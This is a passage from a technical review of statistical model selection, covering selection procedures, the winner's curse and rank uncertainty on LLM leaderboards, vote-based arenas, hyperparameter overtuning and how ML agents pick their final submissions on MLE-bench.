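| Method | What it improves | If the top candidates tie | If errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bechhofer's procedure | Correct and good selection | Still guarantees a good selection | Holds for equal correlations; otherwise use the Bonferroni formula |
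| Gupta's set and Hsu's intervals | Confidence about which candidates could be best, and by how much | Guarantee holds | Same as above |
| Kim and Nelson's elimination | Number of runs for a correct selection | Stops, but without a guarantee | Guarantee holds, because it uses paired differences |
| Bayes-inspired elimination | Number of runs for a correct selection | Stops, but without a guarantee | Proof assumes independent errors |
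| Optimal computing budget allocation | Approximate probability of correct selection | Spends most of the budget on the tied candidates | Standard formula assumes independent errors |
| PULSE | Correct selection on a fixed benchmark | Proof requires a single best model | Guarantee holds |
| Select-LLM | Correct and near-best selection | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Online LLM Picker | Correct selection, and regret during use | No guarantee | No guarantee |
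| CODA | Regret | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Grading in proportion to 1/rank | Ranking of the top systems | No guarantee for a limited budget | Proof of optimality assumes independent errors |

PULSE's guarantee holds even when the models' scores are correlated, because the proof bounds the error in each score separately and then adds up the probabilities of failure. The guarantee does not hold when two models tie for first place, because it depends on the sum of 1/gap², which becomes infinite.

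CODA is more vulnerable to errors that models share. It calculates each model's chance of being the best as if the models' accuracies were independent, and it starts with provisional labels based on the models' majority prediction. If most candidates make the same mistake, these labels are wrong and a model that avoids the mistake looks worse than it is. The first human labels then have to correct this. CODA gives the majority prediction little weight at the start, which should limit the damage.

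A tie doesn't harm the choice, but it can waste a lot of testing. Hong and colleagues describe an elimination procedure from 2016 that guarantees a correct selection however small the best candidate's lead is. It takes longer as the lead shrinks, and with an exact tie it would probably never stop. Its designers also made a version with a margin, which stops when further testing could only separate nearly equal candidates. That version also guarantees a good selection.

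An evaluator can also set a limit based on costs. Harding and Kandasamy imagine a tester who knows the size of the gap between two candidates but not which of them is better. If the gap is large, a few runs are enough. If it is tiny, this tester does best to guess without testing, because finding the answer would cost more than a mistake. The most runs per candidate that the tester would ever use is

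1/(2ec)

where e is 2.718 and c is the cost of one run divided by the cost of a wrong pick. If a wrong pick costs as much as 10,000 runs, the limit is about 1,840 tasks for each candidate. Harding and Kandasamy's algorithm stops there if neither candidate has pulled clearly ahead, and picks the one with the higher score.

This limit assumes that every wrong pick causes the same loss. If the loss is instead proportional to how far the chosen system performs below the best one, cheaper runs raise the limit by less. For example, cutting the price of a run to an eighth raises the limit on the number of tasks fourfold instead of eightfold.

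## How often public leaderboards name the right winner

To find out how often public leaderboards put the best entry first, researchers have simulated leaderboards or resampled the published results of real ones.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives the most direct estimate. It simulated results resembling six tasks from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's former ranking of openly available models. When the simulation redrew the prompts, the top-scoring model was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time. The paper also used a statistical method called multiple comparisons with the best to build 95% sets of plausible winners. These sets contained the best model as often as they should, but held between 8 and 35 models. Simulated votes on Chatbot Arena gave similarly unstable winners.

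These rates do not measure how much accuracy a reader loses by following the leaderboard. When two models are nearly tied, the worse one often wins, but choosing it loses little. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two models have true accuracies of 50% and 50.5%. On simulated benchmarks of 500 tasks, the worse model won 43.4% of the time, but the average regret (the true accuracy lost by choosing the winner) was only 0.2 percentage points.

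### Resampling a real leaderboard

Xu and colleagues reanalysed 14 public benchmarks with an *m-out-of-N bootstrap*, the remedy for near-ties described earlier, in which each resample has fewer tasks (m) than the benchmark (N). For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, it works like this:

1. Make a table with one row per task and one column per entry.
2. Draw 268 rows at random with replacement, keeping each row whole. (The paper sets m to N^0.9, rounded down.)
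3. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks, and record which entry takes each place. Entries that tie share the places between them.
4. Record how much higher the first-placed entry scored on the drawn tasks than on all 500.
5. Repeat 5,000 times.

The average excess from step 4 measures the winner's curse on a test of 268 tasks. Multiplying it by √(m/N), here √(268/500) ≈ 0.73, gives the smaller inflation expected on 500 tasks.

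The places recorded in step 3 form a *rank probability matrix*, with a row for each entry and a column for each place. Each cell holds the share of resamples in which that entry took that place. Cutting 10% of the resamples off each end of a row leaves an 80% interval for the entry's rank.

The last step groups the entries into tiers. It works down from the top of the leaderboard and adds each entry to the current tier if the entry's interval shares at least one place with the intervals of all the tier's members. Otherwise the entry starts a new tier. Requiring a place in common prevents a long chain of overlapping neighbours from putting entries that are far apart in the same tier.

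On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders took 30.5% and 29.0% of first places, and the third-place entry took 26.4%. Both leaders' rank intervals ran from 1st to 6th. The top tier had 13 entries, whose intervals all included 6th place. The estimated inflation was 1.12 points for first place alone. Averaging the corrections for the two tied places gave 0.90 points for each leader.

Results for the other benchmarks varied widely:

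| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Inflation of first place, in points | Top tier with 80% intervals | Top tier with 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 1.1 | 13 | 24 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 1.1 | 6 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 0.9 | 5 | 8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.5 | 9 | 12 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 0.9 | 4 | 5 |
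| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.1 | 5 | 7 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 2.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 1.9 | 4 | 7 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 3.9 | 19 | 30 |

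The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks had the most inflated top scores. Only two benchmarks had a clear leader with 80% intervals, and one with 95% intervals.

The 80% level is a convention, and it is looser than the levels statisticians usually use. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 entries at 80%, 15 at 90%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. None of these percentages is the probability that the tier contains the best entry. Xu and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct tiers as the number of tasks grows without limit. Their proof assumes that the entries fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with gaps between the groups. For a real benchmark of 500 tasks, the method called multiple comparisons with the best gives a firmer guarantee.

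The tiers also depend on how a new benchmark is assumed to differ from the current one. When the researchers let all the tasks from one code repository become easier or harder together, the top tier on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 13 entries to 4. The third-placed entry then came first 33.8% of the time, more often than either leader. Part of the shrinkage is probably due to a difference in method, because this version added only as much noise as a full-size test has, while resamples of 268 tasks are noisier. The tier size of 4 and the 33.8% are both imprecise because they rest on only 12 repositories.

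In the researchers' split-half tests, the correction for inflation cut the average error in the winner's score across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction was less reliable on single benchmarks, particularly small ones. On LiveBench Instruction Following it left 3.2 of 7.8 points uncorrected, and on Tau2 Airline it overcorrected by 1.6 points.

### What a share of first places means

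An entry's 30.5% share of first places estimates how often it would top a new benchmark of similar tasks, which is different from its chance of being truly the best. In the example of the two models at 50% and 50.5%, the second is certainly better but took only 54.1% of first places on average. Near-copies also split first places, which lowers each one's share without making any of them worse. To calculate the chance that an entry is truly the best, an evaluator needs a prior distribution of true performance, as in the Bayesian measures described earlier.

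The inflation estimates are more useful for judging the choice because they give a rough upper limit on regret. Inflation is the sum of regret and the top score's excess over the best entry's true performance, and that excess is never negative on average. By this reasoning, choosing the top entry on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard loses at most about 1.1 points on average compared with choosing the best entry, and the limit for LiveBench Instruction Following is about 3.9 points. These limits are also estimates, and the method underestimated inflation by 0.2 points in the simulation based on SWE-bench Verified. The limits apply only to tasks like those in the benchmark.

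A reader who keeps switching to the latest leader will often gain little. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that the current leaders' scores are inflated by 0.90 points, and seven of the 13 increases were smaller than that.

Some leaderboards have a stable winner. *MS MARCO* (2021) examined two leaderboards for search systems, one of which used 5,793 queries. In 1,000 bootstrap trials, the top system on each never fell below third place, and the researchers concluded that its high rank was not due to luck. An ordinary bootstrap can overstate how secure a lead is, but thousands of queries should separate systems much better than 50 or 500 tasks.

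### Close neighbours and combined scores

Most neighbours in a long ranking score too closely to tell which is better. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 395 models and 28,659 questions from six benchmarks. It tested 394 claims that a model was better than a close neighbour from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was below the usual threshold of 1.645 standard errors. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

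This is weak evidence about models that are far apart. The three leads that passed were those of the top three models, so the top of the leaderboard was better separated than the rest. The first-place model led by 2.61 standard errors.

The leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of their six benchmark scores, which gives luck on small benchmarks a lot of influence. If G benchmarks count equally, benchmark b adds

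v / (G²n)

to the variance of the average, where n is its number of questions and v is the variance of the result on one question. Yang and Chen show the effect with a family of models they trained themselves and scored on two benchmarks. GSM8K had 1,319 questions and MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, had 14,042. GSM8K supplied 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the variance. A lead on a combined score from 15,000 questions may therefore depend mostly on luck in the smallest benchmark. The calculation treats questions as independent. If whole subjects become easier or harder together, MMLU contributes much more of the variance.

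### Ranks on a new task

A model's average rank may be a poor guide to its rank on one particular job. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that rankings differ substantially between MMLU's subjects. Their method in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) predicts where a model would rank on a task that the leaderboard doesn't include. One of their examples is TabArena, which compares 44 models on 51 sets of tabular data. For each model, the method works like this:

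1. On each dataset, test whether each of the other 43 models is significantly better or worse, with a correction for making many comparisons.
2. Turn the counts into a range of ranks. If 3 models are significantly better and 30 are significantly worse, the model ranks between 4th and 14th.
3. Sort the 51 lower ends and the 51 upper ends of these ranges, and cut off the extremes. With a 10% allowance for variation between datasets, the final interval runs from the second-lowest lower end to the second-highest upper end.

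If the ranges in step 2 have a 5% error rate, the final interval contains the model's true rank on a new dataset at least 85% of the time. This holds only if the new dataset comes from the same population as the old ones. Testing on more datasets doesn't necessarily narrow the interval, because some of its width comes from real differences between datasets.

In simulations with tied models, bootstrap intervals for ranks on a single task contained the true rank only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for this method. The test was demanding because an interval had to cover every rank that the tied models shared.

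Checking a leaderboard repeatedly as results arrive causes further errors. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times during a test. Standard methods with a 5% error rate produced at least one false statement about the ranks in 30 to 51% of runs, because each check was another chance for error.

Their alternative imagines gamblers who bet, question by question, that one model will outscore another. If the first model isn't better, the gamblers' wealth is unlikely to grow much. For each possible ordering of the models, the method averages the wealth from the bets that should fail if that ordering is true. It rules out the ordering once this average reaches 20 times the starting stake, and the remaining orderings give each model's possible ranks. The 5% error rate covers all the checks together. The method needs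 a fixed list of models, all answering the same questions in random order, so it suits an evaluator running a benchmark better than a public leaderboard that keeps adding entries.

### Leaderboards based on votes

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous models into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ such that

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

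In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between the top two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) changed the leader. GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, had lost those two votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

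This result is a worst case, because the researchers chose the votes that would affect the ranking most. It shows that the top two models were practically tied. That matters to a developer who advertises first place but hardly at all to someone choosing between the two, and it doesn't show that either was a bad choice.

Removing a few votes can erase a statistically significant lead as well as a negligible one, so this test does not show whether a lead is significant. In a presentation of their work, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. Suppose two equally good models meet 57,600 times. The difference between their numbers of wins has a standard deviation of √57,600, or 240, so a lead of 2 wins is negligible. A lead of 480 wins is two standard deviations, usually enough to count as significant, but removing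 480 well-chosen votes (0.8%) would still erase it. With more votes, leads of more than two standard deviations could also fail the 1% rule.

MT-bench was more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues think this may be because MT-bench uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. But it also had only six models and far fewer votes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

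A few odd votes are more worrying if somebody casts them to manipulate the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. Collecting more honest votes makes such an attack harder but does not remove the rigged votes.

Voters also want different things. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages and found that nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes cancel out. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) shows why this matters with six imaginary models, a to f, and two groups of users. In the first group, 60% of users rank the models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second group, tastes are more mixed. Both groups produce the same share of wins for every pair of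 models, so the leaderboard puts a first and f last for both. Everyone in the second group will find a favourite among the top three models, but 40% of the first group like f best, which the leaderboard ranks last. More votes would not reveal this difference, because the ranking uses only the pairwise results.

### Private tests of many versions

A provider that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score has made a selection before the public sees the leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that Chatbot Arena let some providers do this. They traced 27 private versions to Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. The paper's conference version describes a provider that tested 27 versions and released one in second place. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

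The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck could contribute. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. The highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

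Real versions also differ in quality. The researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. They also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but the paper reports it as about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another.

If the released version keeps receiving votes, the effect of luck on its score will fade, but the advantage from choosing among versions that really differ will remain. That advantage is partly real, since voters do prefer the chosen version. But a provider whose models are weaker on average can outrank a stronger rival that submitted only one version, and readers may wrongly conclude that the provider's models are better overall. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can use.

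Developers who receive more of the arena's votes and prompts have another advantage, which collecting extra votes cannot correct. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

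Singh and colleagues acknowledge good reasons for private testing, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release. They recommend setting a public limit on the number of versions tested, for example three at a time, and permanently publishing every score.

Until leaderboards publish such records, outsiders can only estimate how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before luck became a plausible explanation for its lead. Yang and Chen calculate this by assuming that every version is exactly as good as the rival, which is the case in which luck helps most. They then work out how often the best of k versions would lead by at least the published margin. This depends on how similar the versions are, because near-copies tend to be lucky or unlucky together. In their examples, 27 related versions were as likely to produce such a lead by luck as 5 to 19 independent ones.

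The first-placed model on version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard would keep its statistical support with at most 13 to 17 hidden versions, depending on which of Yang and Chen's two main levels of similarity is assumed. With 27 hidden versions, it would keep that support only if the scores of every pair of versions had a correlation of at least 0.69, or at least 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. The first-placed model on version 2 led by 3.01 standard errors and kept its support with 27 hidden versions in all of their main calculations. The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and there is no evidence that either provider tested that many. The method assumes that the provider decided on its versions in advance, so it does not cover a provider that keeps adjusting a model in response to its scores.

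### Changes in scoring and prompts

Changing the scoring rules can reorder a leaderboard even when the models and questions stay the same. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes how Hugging Face regraded 3,751 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard in February 2025. The old scoring program had rejected some correct answers to MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, because of their unexpected format. After the correction, the average score on that benchmark rose by 4.66 points and its top 20 changed substantially. Some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

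The old program penalised models that wrote their answers in unusual formats, and a longer test would only have measured that penalty more precisely. Whether the penalty was a mistake depends partly on how the model will be used, because a company whose software can read only one format would want a test that rejects all others.

Li, Wu and colleagues report in *Instance-level Randomization* that small changes to the prompt, such as which worked examples it includes, can also alter the ranking of models. Different models do best with different prompts, so a leaderboard that uses one fixed prompt favours some of them. They propose varying the prompt from question to question, which turns this advantage into noise that averaging over more questions can reduce.

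### Choosing from a leaderboard

A reader should start with the results from the tests or voter groups closest to the intended use. A headline ranking that combines many tests or groups is useful mainly to someone who needs one model for many kinds of work.

The next step is to make a shortlist of plausible winners. If the leaderboard publishes results for every task, the reader can calculate the shortlist from them. If it publishes only scores, Gupta's method gives a rough guide. With 100 entries, 500 shared tasks, accuracies near 75% and a correlation of 0.5, the method keeps every entry within about 6 points of the top score. For an arena, the published margins of error help, but they do not account for private testing. Votes cast after a model's release are better evidence than the votes the provider used to choose it.

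Readers can then choose between the shortlisted entries by price, speed or a small test on their own tasks. The entries may still differ in quality. Three in SWE-bench Verified's top tier scored 76.8%, and they are still about 2.1 points behind the leaders after Xu and colleagues' corrections. Choosing one of them makes sense if the saving is worth more than those 2.1 points. If the entries cost the same and no further testing is possible, the highest-scoring one is still the best guess.

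Before adopting a leaderboard entry, it helps to check what was tested. On SWE-bench Verified, an entry is a language model combined with software that lets it edit and run code. Three of the top seven entries used the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus. Two of them scored 79.2%, while the third, with simpler software, scored 76.8%. A company that uses the winning entry's model with its own software is using a different system from the one that won.

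## Hyperparameter search and agents that choose their own final model

Before a model reaches a leaderboard, its developers have usually picked it from many versions. The most systematic way is hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix before training starts, such as the size of each training step or the depth of a decision tree, and one combination of settings is a *configuration*. A search program trains a model with one configuration, scores it on a validation set and moves on to the next. The configuration with the best validation score so far is the leader, and the leader at the end of the search is the pick.

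A search through 500 configurations selects among 500 candidates, usually by their scores on a single validation set. A new configuration takes the lead only by scoring higher, so the best validation score never falls as the search continues. The leading configuration's true performance can still fall, because the new leader may be a worse model with a lucky score.

### Four measures of a search

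Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define four measures of what can go wrong. In terms of accuracy, they are:

- *Overtuning*: the true accuracy of the best leader so far, minus that of the current leader.
- *Test regret*: the true accuracy of the best configuration tried so far, minus that of the current leader.
- *Meta-overfitting*: the current leader's validation accuracy, minus its true accuracy.
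- *Relative overtuning*: overtuning divided by the largest true improvement that any leader has made on the first configuration.

Here they are for an invented search of five configurations:

| Step | Validation accuracy | True accuracy | Leader | Overtuning | Test regret | Meta-overfitting | Relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 76 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 79 | 80 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
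| 3 | 78 | 81 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 82 | 78 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 83 | 75 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 1.25 |

At step 4, the search switches from configuration 2 to configuration 4, whose true performance is 2 points worse, and so loses half of the 4 points it had gained. At step 5, it adopts a configuration worse than the one it started with, so relative overtuning exceeds 1, which Schneider and colleagues call severe.

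Test regret is larger than overtuning here because configuration 3, the best of the five on the test set, was never ahead on validation score during the search. The search would have selected it if the validation scores had been more accurate, but not if it had simply stopped earlier.

Meta-overfitting measures only how inflated the leader's score is, and inflated scores can still lead to the right choice. Overtuning is also an incomplete measure, since a search that keeps a bad first configuration to the end has none. Anyone comparing two search methods should therefore look at the true performance of the configuration each one picks.

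### How often searches overtune

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of search results, which covered several kinds of neural network and other learning methods. The searches tried configurations at random or from a fixed grid, and each collection included scores on a separate test set. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, meaning the search lost more than it had gained and ended with a worse configuration than it started with.

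These shares appear to leave out many searches. Relative overtuning divides by the best improvement on the first configuration, so it is not meaningful when that improvement is close to zero. The researchers therefore considered only searches in which some leader improved on the first configuration by at least 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which excluded about 38.5% of searches.

The severe cases are then about 6% of all searches (10% of the remaining 61.5%). Some of the excluded searches probably kept the first configuration or swapped it for an equally good one, but others may have dropped a good first configuration for a worse one. The share of all searches that ended below their starting point could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 45%. The headline 10% covers only searches in which some leader was noticeably better than the first configuration. The 38.5% may be more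 useful to a developer, because it is the share of searches in which no leader was.

One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches overtuned and more than 15% did so severely. Some of the measured overtuning must be due to luck on the test sets.

### What makes overtuning more likely

One of the seven collections came from a designed experiment, which makes it possible to separate the causes. It crossed four learning methods, three performance metrics, three dataset sizes and four ways of validating, and repeated each combination ten times on each of ten datasets. That makes 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to the results. The estimates below compare each change with a baseline of 500 examples, accuracy as the metric, and a single *holdout*, in which the program trains on 80%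 of the examples and validates on the other 20%:

| Change from the baseline | Odds of any overtuning multiplied by | Change in final test regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 0.76 | −0.005 |
| 5,000 examples | 0.53 | −0.010 |
| Five random holdouts | 0.77 | −0.005 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 0.75 | −0.006 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.62 | −0.007 |
| ROC AUC as the metric | 2.06 | +0.012 |
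| Log loss as the metric | 1.25 | about 0 |

With the simplest learning method, the baseline search had a regret of about 0.011, or 1.1 points of accuracy, so the larger effects are substantial. The effects come from a model that ignores interactions, so they cannot simply be added together. The size of the validation set explains much of the pattern. A 20% holdout from 500 examples contains 100, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 points. With 5,000 examples, the holdout contains 1,000 and the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

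ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and log loss penalises confident wrong predictions. Overtuning was more frequent with both metrics than with accuracy, but when it occurred, it was smaller relative to what the search had gained. More flexible learning methods overtuned more. The odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model.

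Longer searches overtuned more often, but in the fitted model the odds of overtuning stopped rising after roughly three-quarters of the 500 configurations.

Many developers use Bayesian optimisation instead of random search. It predicts from earlier scores which configurations are promising and tries those next. This could increase overtuning, because the search adapts to the quirks of the validation set. In a comparison of searches with 250 configurations, two Bayesian optimisation programs, HEBO and SMAC3, overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts. HEBO also lowered test regret by 0.002, while SMAC3 made no significant difference to it.

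### Remedies for hyperparameter search

Cross-validation is the most dependable remedy in these results. Training each configuration five times lowered test regret by about 0.006, and training each one 25 times lowered regret by only about 0.0015 more. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to train only the leading configurations 25 times, as in the elimination procedures described earlier.

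Another remedy is to draw a new split of the data for each configuration, so that no configuration can benefit from one lucky split throughout the search. Across all the settings, this *reshuffling* made overtuning slightly more common. With a single holdout and ROC AUC, however, it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and lowered test regret by 0.006. It also raised meta-overfitting by 0.055 in that setting, which means the winner's score became a much worse estimate of its performance even though the choice of winner improved.

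Schneider and colleagues tested a rule that stops a Bayesian search early, when the remaining gains look small compared with the noise in cross-validation. The rule helped only a little. They suggest that stopping too soon can also miss configurations that really are better.

Holding back a second set of data for the final choice leaves less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque, who tuned one type of model on 118 datasets and found that this made the final models worse. The normal model from earlier shows how having less data also affects the final choice. Suppose a developer has 1,000 validation tasks and 100 candidates whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. Choosing on all 1,000 tasks gives a regret of 0.9 points, while choosing on only a reserved 500 gives a regret of 1.4. If the candidates did not depend on earlier scores, pooling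 the data is better for choosing, and a reserved set is useful only for reporting how good the winner is.

### Comparing two searches

Developers often choose between two learning methods by tuning each one and comparing the best scores. This favors the method with more trials. If two methods are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 configurations will score, on average, about one standard deviation higher than the best of 10.

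Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, examine ways to correct for this. From the results of B trials, they estimate the best score that a shorter search of n trials would have found on average. One estimator sorts the scores from lowest, X(1), to highest, X(B), and calculates

V = Σ X(i) × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

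The bracketed term is the probability that the i-th score is the highest of n scores drawn at random with replacement. If three trials scored 70, 74 and 78, the estimate for a search of two trials is (1 × 70 + 3 × 74 + 5 × 78)/9, or 75.8.

This estimator is biased downward, but an unbiased alternative led to more wrong choices when Dodge and colleagues compared the two. They ran 100 trials of each of two text classifiers, then repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 results for each and checked which classifier appeared better. When n equals B, the unbiased estimator is the top score, so the experiment compares the usual practice with a smoothed version of it. Comparing top scores led to the wrong choice more often than comparing values of V, because a top score depends on a single lucky or unlucky trial. The test used only validation scores, so it shows which choice would hold up after a longer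 search, not which classifier does better on new data.

### Agents that choose what to submit

AI agents now run whole searches on their own, writing new training code as well as adjusting settings. MLE-bench tests this with 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent may train dozens of models in a day, but it must choose its submission without seeing the test results. The benchmark compares that submission with the human entries.

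Agents lose a good deal of performance when they choose their final model. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain comes from seeing the test scores, so no real selection procedure could achieve all of it.

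How the agent organises its work affects the loss. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave the same language model, GLM 5.2, 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench tasks and compared five arrangements. In best-of-N, the agent makes independent attempts of up to six hours each and submits the one with the highest validation score. In three others, each attempt builds on an earlier one: the latest (chain), the best so far (greedy), or one chosen to balance promising and neglected attempts (UCB1). In the last, one agent works in a single session for the whole day. The results are percentiles, meaning the percentage of human entries that the agent beat:

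| Arrangement | Submission chosen on validation score | Best submission in hindsight | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Best-of-N and the single session produced almost equally good best submissions, but the single session's pick was 5.1 points better, and nearly all of that difference came from the final choice. A small gap between the best submission and the pick is not enough, however. The chain chose well among its submissions, but they were weaker, so its pick was hardly better than best-of-N's.

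Running several agents at once can widen the gap between the best submission in hindsight and the one the agents choose. In a 12-hour test on 14 tasks, Brilliantov and colleagues ran three parallel sessions instead of one. The best submission in hindsight rose from 63.2 to 70.4, but the chosen submission rose only from 58.8 to 59.8. In a 24-hour test with a slightly different setup, the hindsight figure rose by 2.5 points and the chosen one by 1.3, well within the noise. Three sessions produce more submissions than one, so the best in hindsight would rise somewhat through luck alone.

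Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that the validation scores were not comparable. Each independent attempt makes its own split of the data, so one attempt's 85% may come from easier examples than another's 84%. A single session tends to reuse one split, so its scores are comparable. In the earlier formulas, a shared split gives the candidates correlated errors that cancel in a comparison. If they are right, the gap should grow with the number of different splits rather than the number of submissions, but nobody has tested this yet.

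They did try three remedies for best-of-N, in 12-hour runs:

| Remedy | Submission chosen on validation score | Best submission in hindsight | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Stricter instructions about validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Validation labels hidden from the agent | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| All attempts start from one shared baseline | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

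Starting attempts from a shared baseline shrank the gap most and led to the worst picks, because those attempts produced weaker models. None of the remedies clearly improved the submission, and each figure is uncertain by several points.

Results on other benchmarks are similar. In *OWE-Bench*, the engineering benchmark described earlier, agents can also see a development score as they work. In a planned follow-up with 576 runs, choosing the version with the best development score instead of the last version changed the hidden score by −0.0008, which is indistinguishable from zero. The best version in hindsight was 0.028 better than the last, though about half of that was grading noise on one of the two tasks. In one group of runs, the development score had reached its maximum, so it could not distinguish between later versions.

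*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), in which agents improve a system over many rounds, shows that validation scores can also mislead people comparing agents. GPT-6-Astra had the highest validation score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, but scored 13.5% on the test tasks, below Kimi-K3's 22.4%. Each agent's validation score is the best of its many attempts, so the winner's curse inflates it.

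### Fixed scoring and separate selection data

AIRA2, the agent system that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built at Meta, takes scoring out of the agent's hands. Before the search begins, the system divides the labelled data once:

1. The agents train their models on 80% of the data.
2. A separate program scores every model on another 10%, the search set. The agents see the scores but not the labels, and the scores decide which models they develop further.
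3. When the search ends, the system makes its final choice on the last 10%, which played no part in the search.

The researchers compared the full system with a version in which agents made their own data splits and reported their own scores. On 30 MLE-bench tasks, the full system reached the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. The self-scoring version reached the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and was at the 56.3rd after 72. By these figures, the full system led by 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

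Earlier researchers had seen the same stall and blamed overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested that explanation by making the final choice on the search set, which the agents had tried to score well on throughout the run. Overfitting to that set should have made the picks worse over time, but they kept improving and were almost as good as those made on the untouched data. The team concludes that noisy and inconsistent scoring caused the earlier stall. In one case, a bug gave a model a perfect validation score, so no later model could score higher even if it was better.

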